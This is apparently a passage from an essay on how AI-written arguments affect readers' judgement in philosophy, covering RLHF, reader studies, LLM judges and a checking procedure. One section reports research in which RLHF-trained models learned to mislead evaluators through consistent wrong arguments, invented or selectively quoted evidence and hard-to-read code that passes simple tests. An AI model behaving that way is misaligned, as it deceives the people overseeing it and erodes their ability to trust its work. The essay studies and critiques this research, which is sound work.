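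AI raised apparent confidence most for the writers who had seemed least confident, by 18.3 points at the 10th percentile compared with 2.6 at the 90th. Part of this difference would have appeared without AI, because paragraphs that get unluckily low ratings tend to be rated higher when measured again. But the standard deviation of the confidence ratings also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5, and that kind of luck does not explain the drop.

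Once careless writers can produce polished essays almost as often as careful writers, readers can infer little from polish about whether a writer was careful. This can happen even if careful writers' essays stay as good as before.

Readers who learned to interpret polish when it took effort to produce may keep interpreting it the same way. The employers on Freelancer.com, who find out whether the job gets done, partly adjusted in under two years but still gave some weight to a quality that had stopped predicting success. Readers of philosophy get almost no such feedback, so they will probably adjust more slowly.

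The loss is small, because polish was never strong evidence that an argument was sound. Careful philosophers write polished defenses of incompatible views, and wealthy or busy people have long been able to hire someone to write for them.

### Training towards approval

RLHF usually has three steps:

1. People rate or compare a model's answers.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings.
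3. They then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) selects for answers that raters approve of, so correctness affects the result only to the extent that the raters recognise it. An author who keeps the most convincing of ten drafts selects in a similar way, but RLHF can do so across many thousands of answers.

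Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to detect. They used two small language models, one for a reading task and one for programming. In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of such tasks then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

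Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of answers with supporting arguments and the other on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table compares evaluators' judgements before and after RLHF, using 250 questions per task.

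| Task and reward | Change in share of answers approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes both before and after, so they were not being lazy.

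Wen and colleagues report that before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which helped people catch the error. After RLHF, such arguments were more consistent, so evaluators lost that clue. The arguments also contained invented or selectively quoted evidence that evaluators found more convincing than the earlier model's inventions, some of which had been nonsensical.

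In the programming task, by contrast, incorrect programs became harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer labelled parts. Evaluators who could not follow them ran simple tests instead, which the programs passed. Training on approval therefore favours whatever gets work past the raters, even if it makes the work harder to process. This was coherence in the reading task and may have been obscurity in the programming task.

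### Whether the experiment was realistic

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this work. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task, each of their models gave a single letter, "A" or "B", for about 98% of questions. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues released already chose "B" 88.5% of the time. Such a strong preference for one letter would be unexpected if the models were basing their answers on the passage.

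A possible explanation lies in the training code, which cut passages off after fewer than 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), although they averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-4o, whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. GPT-4o's answer was no for about 86% to 88% of questions. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. Since the model in training usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could teach the model little except how to sound right.

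Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward model by giving both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They also switched to a newer model that could read longer texts and had it reason step by step before answering. To separate the effects of these changes from that of the repair, they ran the new model with the old faults. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement.

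In the original setting, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. In the last test, with the new model, accuracy no longer fell, even though the passages were still missing. Something about the older model or the way it answered must therefore also have contributed to the original pattern.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the version with the task-specific reward model. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% comes from that version, though its reward model also lacked the passage. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not test this.

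The original team defended both choices. It argued that a reward model without the article imitates ordinary supervision, because real raters do not have time to check a long article against every answer. Judges in earlier research had also worked without the full passage. The team added that widely used training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise. It maintains that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepts that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

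This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since people who rate chatbot answers often spend a minute or less on each. But Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier research had other information, and the 2024 paper mentions neither choice. The shortened passages are also much harder to defend, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a story would not normally hide most of the story from it.

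The evaluators did accept many more wrong answers from these particular models after training, and that measurement still stands. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that a standard, well-built RLHF process has this effect, or any estimate of how large the effect would be. Wen and colleagues' comparison points to the reward as the cause. When they rewarded a model for correctness instead of approval, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

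The repaired experiment doesn't show that RLHF is harmless either, because a model can be wrong less often and still be more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, as in the repaired experiment, but also raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 47% to 70%, as in the original. Accepted errors would fall from 24% of all answers to 20%, so the evaluators would be slightly better off overall, even though each mistake would be harder to catch.

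In one respect, the faulty experiment is closer to philosophy than the repaired one. People who rate two arguments about free will see the question, the possible answers and the arguments, but they have no passage in which to look up the truth. A reward model trained on their ratings cannot do better. If a model learns mainly to sound right when nobody can tell whether it is right, we should expect this in philosophy. The resemblance is only partial, because a rater can find an invalid step in an argument without looking anything up. It is strongest for disputed premises, such as the claim that a person is responsible only if they could have done otherwise.

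Some evidence from larger models suggests that approval and distortion are hard to separate. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people's political opinions seem more extreme, which most writers said they did not want. In an experiment with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, they generated several versions of each paragraph and used reward models to pick the one that changed the writer's apparent stance least. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but it also made the text seem less clear and less confident. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A developer who trains a model on user preferences would therefore have some reason to leave the exaggeration in.

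### What readers make of AI-written arguments

Studies of readers mostly measure whether people like AI-written arguments or change their minds after reading them. A sound argument should also please and persuade, so neither result shows that a reader made a mistake. Only some of this research can therefore help answer whether AI text misleads people.

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) come closest to the case of philosophy in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* In 2023 they recruited 16 philosophy scholars and students, a few of whom later dropped out. Every year, these participants suggested questions they thought would best distinguish people from machines. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one question, and a language model answered all of them. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

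| Year | Model | Average rating of AI answers | Average rating of human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025, participants rated the AI answers higher on all six qualities they scored. The lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). The ratings for argumentative rigour were 4.4 against 3.9.

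The AI answers may simply have been better. They seemed better to people who know the subject, which casts doubt on the assumption that experts can recognize AI philosophy by its shallowness. But there were only eleven human answers a year, and Meng and colleagues report no tests of statistical significance. Participants also received only 40 yuan (about six dollars) a year, so the professors may not have tried very hard.

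The ratings cannot show whether the arguments were sound, because there were no known correct answers to check them against. Even a score for accuracy or rigour records what a rater thought. Such scores may also be less independent than they look. In Röttger and colleagues' data, writers who seemed more extreme also seemed clearer and more confident, so one strong impression can affect several ratings at once.

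The philosophers became more critical of AI in interviews, even as they gave its answers higher marks. One said in 2025 that AI excelled at "philosophy soup", which soothes readers without challenging a question's premises. If that is right, such answers did well in the blind ratings.

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to measure persuasiveness and logic separately. They built PERSUASIO, a platform for debates with formal rules, and ran 192 debates on British politics. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems based on three language models. Under the rules, a debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. In a separate task, 3,234 people compared pairs of short extracts and said which speaker made the more persuasive arguments.

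AI systems took the top nine places in the readers' ranking. In the ranking based on the rules, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The system that readers liked best, a version of GPT-4o that used additional AI agents and a database of political arguments, came 13th under the rules. The student whom readers ranked last came 10th under the rules.

Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between rhetoric and logic. The gap is real, but the rules measured logic only loosely. A debater could lose only by conceding, so admitting a good point might lose the debate at once. The models also decided for themselves whether they had conceded, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some may concede more readily than others. Readers judged four-turn extracts, whereas the rules applied to whole debates. The results therefore show that sounding persuasive differs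 from holding out in a debate, but not that the students' arguments were sounder.

The largest test of persuasion is Röttger and colleagues' experiment with 7,996 readers. Each reader rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, read a paragraph about it, and then rated their agreement again. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than paragraphs that people had written alone. The advantage was 2.87 points when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but there was none when it had changed this only a little.

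This is good evidence that AI assistance makes writing slightly more persuasive, but weaker evidence that impressions of the writer are responsible. AI changes impressions most when the original paragraph is poor, so the larger advantage may partly reflect comparison with weaker human writing. Readers also found AI-assisted paragraphs much more informative, by 23.4 points, and someone who changes their mind after learning a relevant fact has not been misled. The experiment could not count errors because the proposals were matters of political opinion.

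In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) counted the errors people made when judging arguments. They took 200 short arguments containing known fallacies, such as circular reasoning, and had language models write 800 versions with more emotional wording. One rewritten circular argument included the phrase "a heartbreakingly shortened lifespan". Three people read each argument, named its fallacy if they saw one, and rated how convincing it was.

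Emotional wording made people worse at identifying the fallacies. Their average score on a scale from 0 to 1, which accounts for both missed fallacies and wrong labels, fell from 0.56 to about 0.48. The share of arguments they considered fallacious at all fell from 91% to 86%. Yet they found the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. People can evidently make more mistakes about an argument without being more persuaded by it, so a study that measured only persuasion would have missed most of this effect.

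Adding loaded words to an argument generally did more harm than adding a story or a vivid image. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because loaded words scattered through the argument obscure the fallacy, while a story or image comes in a new sentence that leaves the original fallacy intact and visible.

Two features of the experiment make the size of the effect uncertain. In an earlier test, the models had preserved the original reasoning in only 89% of cases. Chen and colleagues then dropped the method that disrupted the reasoning most often, but some readers may still have lost marks for correctly judging an argument whose reasoning had changed. Every argument was also fallacious, so the experiment cannot show whether readers became worse at telling good arguments from bad or more lenient towards all of them. The models were told to add emotion, so the result is weak evidence of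 how they write by default.

AI can also change an argument by passing it on. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had a language model relay the important parts of a text to a fresh copy of itself 100 times in a row, in each of 100 separate chains. In one test, the text was a 195-word news story with 26 trackable details. On average, fewer than nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The town's name always survived, but quotations and hedges, such as a councillor's remark that costs were "likely to increase", were among the first details lost.

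People who read texts that had gone through such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and saw less balance between different views. The poorer memory is unsurprising, because the news story had shrunk to about 50 words. The higher credibility is more worrying, because the texts had lost evidence.

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to extremely assertive. The chains made the tentative versions more assertive and the assertive ones more cautious, until all ten had almost the same moderate tone. Like polish that takes little effort to produce, the tone was no longer informative, and a reader at the end of the chain couldn't tell from it how certain the original author had been.

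In philosophy, losing a hedge can change whether an argument works. "Determinism probably rules out responsibility" may be a defensible premise even if the same claim without "probably" is not. Objections can be lost too. After passing through 100 models, a text that had presented three perspectives on data privacy kept fewer than one of them on average, and only 59% of the final texts still mentioned that every approach involves trade-offs. Few real texts pass through that many models, but a reader of a summary of a summary could already be missing the qualification that would have made them doubt the conclusion.

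### Track record as a separate reason for trust

None of this shows that AI-written arguments are worse than human ones. If stronger models write sounder arguments than weaker models or most people do, readers have good reason to give those arguments more credit. That reason is the author's track record, not the feeling that an argument works, so it applies before they start reading and equally to arguments they find clumsy.

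A model's arguments can become sound more often even as its mistakes become harder to notice. As a hypothetical example, suppose an older model's arguments are sound half the time and its mistakes are fairly easy to notice. A newer model is right much more often, but nearly everything it writes feels right.

| | Share of arguments that are sound | Sound ones that feel right | Unsound ones that feel right | Chance of soundness if it feels right | Chance of soundness if it does not |
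|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Newer model | 80% | 99% | 94% | 81% | 40% |

A reader should trust the newer model more, although a feeling of insight is now almost useless for judging whether its arguments are sound. The feeling raised the chance that an argument was sound by 17 percentage points with the older model, but raises it by only one point with the newer model. A sense that something is wrong is still informative, but the reader will rarely have it.

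The newer model's 80% share is hard to discover, because someone has to establish which of its past arguments were sound by a method that doesn't depend on how they felt to readers. This is possible in reading comprehension, where the questions have known answers, and the 72% accuracy in Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment is a small track record of this kind. The rise in philosophers' ratings from 2.85 to 4.35 is not such a record, because it reflects how often experts approved of the answers. A reader who relied on it would be trusting the same sort of feeling in other people.

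A model's record in mathematics or programming may partly predict how well it reasons in philosophy. A model that rarely makes an invalid step in a proof will probably make few in an argument about ethics. But that record is much weaker evidence that the argument's premises are true. Philosophers who disagree about free will are often equally good at logic but accept different premises. A good record is therefore most useful when the reader has independent reasons to accept the premises.

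The user's instructions to the model also matter. In the PERSUASIO debates, the models argued for the left or the right as instructed. A user can ask a model for the best case that free will is compatible with determinism, or the best case that it isn't, and get either. At most one of these arguments is sound, however good the model is. A model's track record on questions where it was free to follow the evidence does not apply to essays like these. A reader who sees only the finished essay usually cannot tell whether the model reached the conclusion itself or was asked to argue for it.

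## What checking adds to a first impression

Readers can test an essay's premises and steps without knowing how it was written. It is hard to measure how much this improves their verdict in philosophy, because there is no answer key. The most direct evidence comes from a group of experts who rated the same philosophical arguments separately and then discussed their ratings for several hours. One of them also rechecked her own ratings before the discussion.

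### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues start from the idea that people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it struggles with infinite amounts of well-being. Utilitarians and their opponents can both see that this objection hardly weakens a version of the theory that covers only finite cases.

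The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short texts, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters score each critique on seven dimensions. Multiplying its scores for centrality and strength gives a measure of how far it refutes the text, so a critique that half refutes a claim carrying half the weight of an argument refutes a quarter of the argument. Raters also score "dead weight", the share of a critique that contributes nothing to the criticism, and whether it keeps to a single issue.

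Several of the rubric's rules prevent a critique from earning credit for how it sounds. Raters give "X is wrong, for these reasons" the same strength rating as "X may be wrong, for these reasons", because only the reasons count. A critique earns nothing for pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, or for saying that a text fails to justify its claims without specifying which claims and what is wrong with them. If a text is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Good writing and insight may still lift a middling critique's overall score from about 0.5 to 0.6.

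### The experts' second thoughts

In the test, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated 43 and 23 of them. They first worked without seeing one another's ratings, then discussed the ratings in meetings for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument, not merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues averaged the final ratings and measured how far each earlier set was from that average.

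The distance measure gives half the weight to the overall score and divides the rest among the other dimensions, so two raters who differ by 0.1 on everything are 0.1 apart. By this measure, Claude Opus 4's verdict on the mistaken Aunt Dahlia critique was 0.73 from that of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset. Cooper double-checked most of her ratings in the test before seeing anyone else's.

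| Ratings | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after double-checking | 0.077 |
| First ratings, range across raters | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Ratings after discussion, range across raters | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best language model tested | 0.169 |

Double-checking removed more than a third of the distance and left Cooper's ratings close to everyone's ratings after the discussion. She could also consult the best language models' ratings while double-checking, but they seemed to her to help little compared with looking again.

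Some of this improvement is automatic, because the final average includes Cooper's final ratings. If she changed a rating and kept the new one, the average moved towards it by between a sixth and a quarter of the change, so even a random change would tend to look like a small improvement. Some of her corrections may also have been more about scoring than reasoning. She had rated many of the critiques under earlier versions of the rubric, and large disagreements about correctness often arose because raters had estimated the share of true claims in a critique by eye and got it wrong.

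The test may understate what checking can do, because it compares one careful look with two. Cooper's first ratings took minutes, while most readers start from a few seconds of attention. But most readers also lack Cooper's practice, so a second look might help them less.

The largest limitation is that agreement isn't truth. Six experts with similar training can share a blind spot, and discussion would not reveal it.

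The discussion showed that most large disagreements between raters came from different interpretations of the text or the critique, or from different views about how much detail a critique needs to refute something. Nearly all of these disagreements shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

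Three large disagreements remained. In one, each side found the other's reading of the text implausible. Another was about the comparison of the two people without legs. The third was about a critique of a proposal to move households so that every district matched the country's ethnic make-up. The critique objected that people have a right to choose where they live, and raters could not agree whether anyone making the proposal would already have considered that. Their overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

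When two readers disagree about an argument, they may well be judging different interpretations of it. Neither can tell this from how convincing the text feels, because that feeling is a response to the reader's own interpretation.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can also study checking with language models, by asking the same model for a verdict with and without reasoning. In the 2025 tests, models rated critiques of the same text, and Cooper and colleagues counted how often a model ranked two critiques in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that Cooper had rated further apart. Random guessing produced an error of 0.173, and GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080.

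Extra reasoning barely helped. Of ten pairs of models with and without a "thinking" mode, the thinking version did better in six, worse in three and equally well in one, and no difference exceeded 0.015. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify, and that it did not carry over to this task. But every model was prompted to think step by step, so the comparison was between some reasoning and more reasoning.

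*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a small test with newer models that comes closer to comparing first impressions with judgments made after reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it gave a rating immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first, a reduction of almost a quarter. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller model, the error fell only from 0.108 to 0.100. Perhaps reasoning helps more when a model is better at it, though two models are too few to be confident of this. Similarly, the students in the syllogism experiments gained little from rethinking because most had no method for finding their mistakes.

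The same work shows that a first impression can improve without checking. After training on 262 expert-rated critiques, the Qwen model still answered immediately, but its error on unseen critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053. This fits the view that quick judgments become reliable through feedback. But the feedback was expert opinion, so the model learned to predict what an expert would say, which is useful only to the extent that the expert is right.

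Before this training, the Qwen model often gave high scores to bad critiques that other models had written. Among critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below, it gave 29% of the 58 model-written ones a score of at least 0.9, compared with 10% of the 42 human-written ones. Its ratings hardly changed when the researchers reworded the critiques, which is evidence against polished wording as the cause. Model judges had also helped select the model-written critiques for the dataset, and some of those selected were bad ones that the judges had rated highly.

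*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. A model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the creators put the highest achievable score at about 85, because the experts' own ratings vary. This rating test makes up 60% of the index, and the rest measures whether a model's beliefs are consistent and how well it reasons about certain problems in decision theory. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the limit of the rating test in about a year.

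A reader can get a fairly good second opinion on an argument from a current AI model, and these opinions will probably improve. The model is most useful as a source of objections that the reader can examine. A verdict without reasons that the argument is sound is a prediction of what certain experts would say.

### Attempts to make readers more careful

Many people who could find a flaw in an argument never look for one. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that a simple remedy was to print the text in a hard-to-read font. They gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 cents seems right. Students who read the puzzles in the hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, and the others solved 1.90. Alter and colleagues believed that people mistook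 the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problem, and so thought harder.

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. The 7,367 participants solved an average of 1.42 puzzles with the hard-to-read font and 1.43 with the normal one. The original effect came entirely from one puzzle, which only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font had solved. Half of another sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the original comparison group had probably just done unusually badly.

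Since a font might help only people who are capable of solving the puzzles, Meyer and colleagues later told participants that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Even among the 2,145 people who then solved all three, the font had made no difference to their first attempts. It slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, without improving their answers.

Alter and colleagues had also reported that a hard-to-read font helped people judge syllogisms. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their effect as *d* = 0.64, compared with −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.01) in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known experiments. In a partial exception from a neighbouring field, Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, found that such a font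 made people's choices depend less on how the options were worded, but found no reliable effect in tests with four such scenarios. Overall, a hard-to-read font doesn't seem to make people reason better.

Asking people to judge truth from the start has better support. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, repetition had much less effect on people who had judged a statement's truth when they first saw it. A reader of philosophy could do the same by asking "is that true?" at each premise. The benefit may be smaller than it was for trivia, though, because the question can only bring to mind what the reader already knows.

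Another approach is to give readers information from outside the text. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018), in *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, gave people advice about whether statements were true. The advice stayed available throughout and was labeled highly valid. Ease of processing still affected the ratings in all four experiments. People seemed to add the two influences together, so ease raised a rating by about the same amount whatever the advice was. If this holds for arguments, a reader who learns that most specialists reject a premise will believe it less, but still more than if it had been badly written.

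Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tried to make information about a text's verification and sources harder to overlook. They showed 81 people short passages about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were accurate, while others were fluent but made up, such as an account of silk-making under a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty". Some passages came with a panel showing how many of their claims had been verified and from which sources. Others had just a banner saying that AI had produced the text, or no label at all. Participants rated each passage from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

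| Shown with the passage | Invented passages | Accurate passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Panel showing support | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

The panel had a large effect, but it was always right because the researchers set it by hand. The result shows that people will use a trustworthy indicator, but it doesn't show that one can be built. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the topic. For instance, all the invented passages with a panel were about matcha, and all the accurate passages with nothing beside them were about quantum computing.

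Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic version, which searched the web for support and lowered an answer's score if a model contradicted itself when asked the same question five times. They tested it on 200 AI-written answers, of which 41 were false. When a true and a false answer were picked at random, the true one scored higher about 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The amount of support found online did no better than chance alone, partly because popular misconceptions also have plenty of sources.

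Philosophy would be harder still for such a system. A panel could confirm that a philosopher said what an essay attributes to her. But it couldn't use reputable sources to settle whether people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, because many such sources support each side.

### A checking procedure

None of these aids examines the argument on the reader's behalf, so the reader has to do it. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

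1. Restate the argument in numbered premises.
2. Fix the meaning of its key terms.
3. Look for a counterexample.
4. Read the best objection.
5. Return to it later.

Suppose an essay tells the story of a thief with a terrible childhood and concludes that nobody is to blame for anything if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Without the story, its argument might be:

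1. A person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

Restating the argument shows which sentences have to be true. Here it also shows that the childhood supports neither premise, even though it made the conclusion feel right. The evidence that restating an argument helps is indirect. People who write out an explanation or justification often discover that they understood less than they thought, as in the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype AI system that records philosophical arguments in this way. It stores the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so that a critic can attack either. It can also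 check formalised arguments with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean can confirm that line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, but not that either premise is true. Numbered premises do not rule out error either, since the Aunt Dahlia argument already had them.

The next step is to check whether the key terms mean the same thing throughout. "Could have done otherwise" might mean that the thief would have acted differently if he had chosen to, or that he could have acted differently with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. Premise 1 is easy to accept in the first sense, but premise 2 follows from determinism only in the second. If the essay uses a different sense in each premise, the argument is invalid. If it uses the second sense in both, premise 1 needs a defence that the story does not provide. Cooper and colleagues found that most large disagreements came from differing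 interpretations, which is a good reason to take this step, but they did not test whether readers judge better after settling the meanings of terms on their own.

A single counterexample can defeat a general premise. Harry Frankfurt proposed a famous counterexample to premise 1 in 1969. In a common version, a scientist secretly puts a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for a certain candidate if he shows any sign of wavering. Jones votes for that candidate for his own reasons, and the device never activates. He could not have voted otherwise, yet he seems responsible for his vote.

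In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested how well language models take this step. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample to a definition of an everyday concept such as "game" or "neighbour", another revised the definition, and the process repeated. Some counterexamples worked, such as a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself but is still playing a game, which shows that a game is not simply an activity done for fun. Others failed, such as a family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away, which was meant to show that neighbours can live far apart. Two miles can be close in the countryside.

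Five people with philosophical training judged 60 of these counterexamples, all written by Claude Opus 4.5. They accepted 32% on average, while the model itself accepted 60%. Pairs of the human judges gave the same verdict on only 57% to 78% of the cases. Whether a counterexample succeeds can depend on an intuition, and readers should be as suspicious of a clever counterexample as of a clever argument.

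More counterexamples did not keep improving the definitions. In Drucker and Mahowald's 50-round chains, which mixed several models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but Opus 4.5's ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after the second round. Opus 4.5 rated 48% of the first counterexamples as valid, but only 9% of the last. The study tested models rather than readers, but its results suggest putting most effort into the first few counterexamples and checking each one before revising anything.

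False alarms also affect how much a reader learns from searching for flaws. Suppose half of the arguments someone reads are sound, and they find a flaw in 60% of the unsound ones. The table shows how much they learn from the search, depending on how often they also "find" a flaw in a sound argument.

| Sound arguments in which the reader "finds" a flaw | Chance of soundness if the reader finds no flaw | Chance of soundness if the reader finds one |
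|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 14% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |

In the second row, the reader learns little from finding a flaw. They can learn more by testing each objection before accepting it, for example by checking how the argument's defenders would reply.

Reading the best objection brings in considerations that neither the author nor the reader thought of. In the free will case, the reader also needs the best objection to Frankfurt's example. Defenders of premise 1 ask how the device can predict what Jones is about to do. If some earlier sign guarantees his choice, the example seems to assume determinism, and whether people are responsible under determinism is the question in dispute. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have chosen otherwise. Frankfurt's supporters have answers to this, so the reader will probably finish without a verdict. But the reader will know that the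 argument depends on premise 1 and what they would have to settle to accept that premise.

In the experts' discussions, hearing other people's reasons resolved most of the large disagreements, which gives this step some support. Live discussion has an advantage over reading because a colleague can say "that isn't what I meant". The experiments on advice suggest that an objection will not remove the effect of a well-written essay, so the objection is better compared with the numbered premises than with the essay itself.

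Cooper's second look comes closest to testing whether it helps to return to an argument later, though it does not separate the benefit of a break from that of extra work. Returning also carries a risk, because an argument becomes more familiar each time, and students with little at stake agreed more with weak arguments they had already seen. Starting from the numbered premises should reduce this risk, since the reader does not reread the author's phrasing.

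It also helps to write down the first verdict, with a rough probability, before checking anything. Otherwise, readers can easily believe afterwards that they had doubts all along. After fifty arguments, a reader with such notes can count how many of those that felt right at first failed a later check. The count will miss flaws the checks never found and include some false alarms, but it helps the reader judge how far to trust that feeling.
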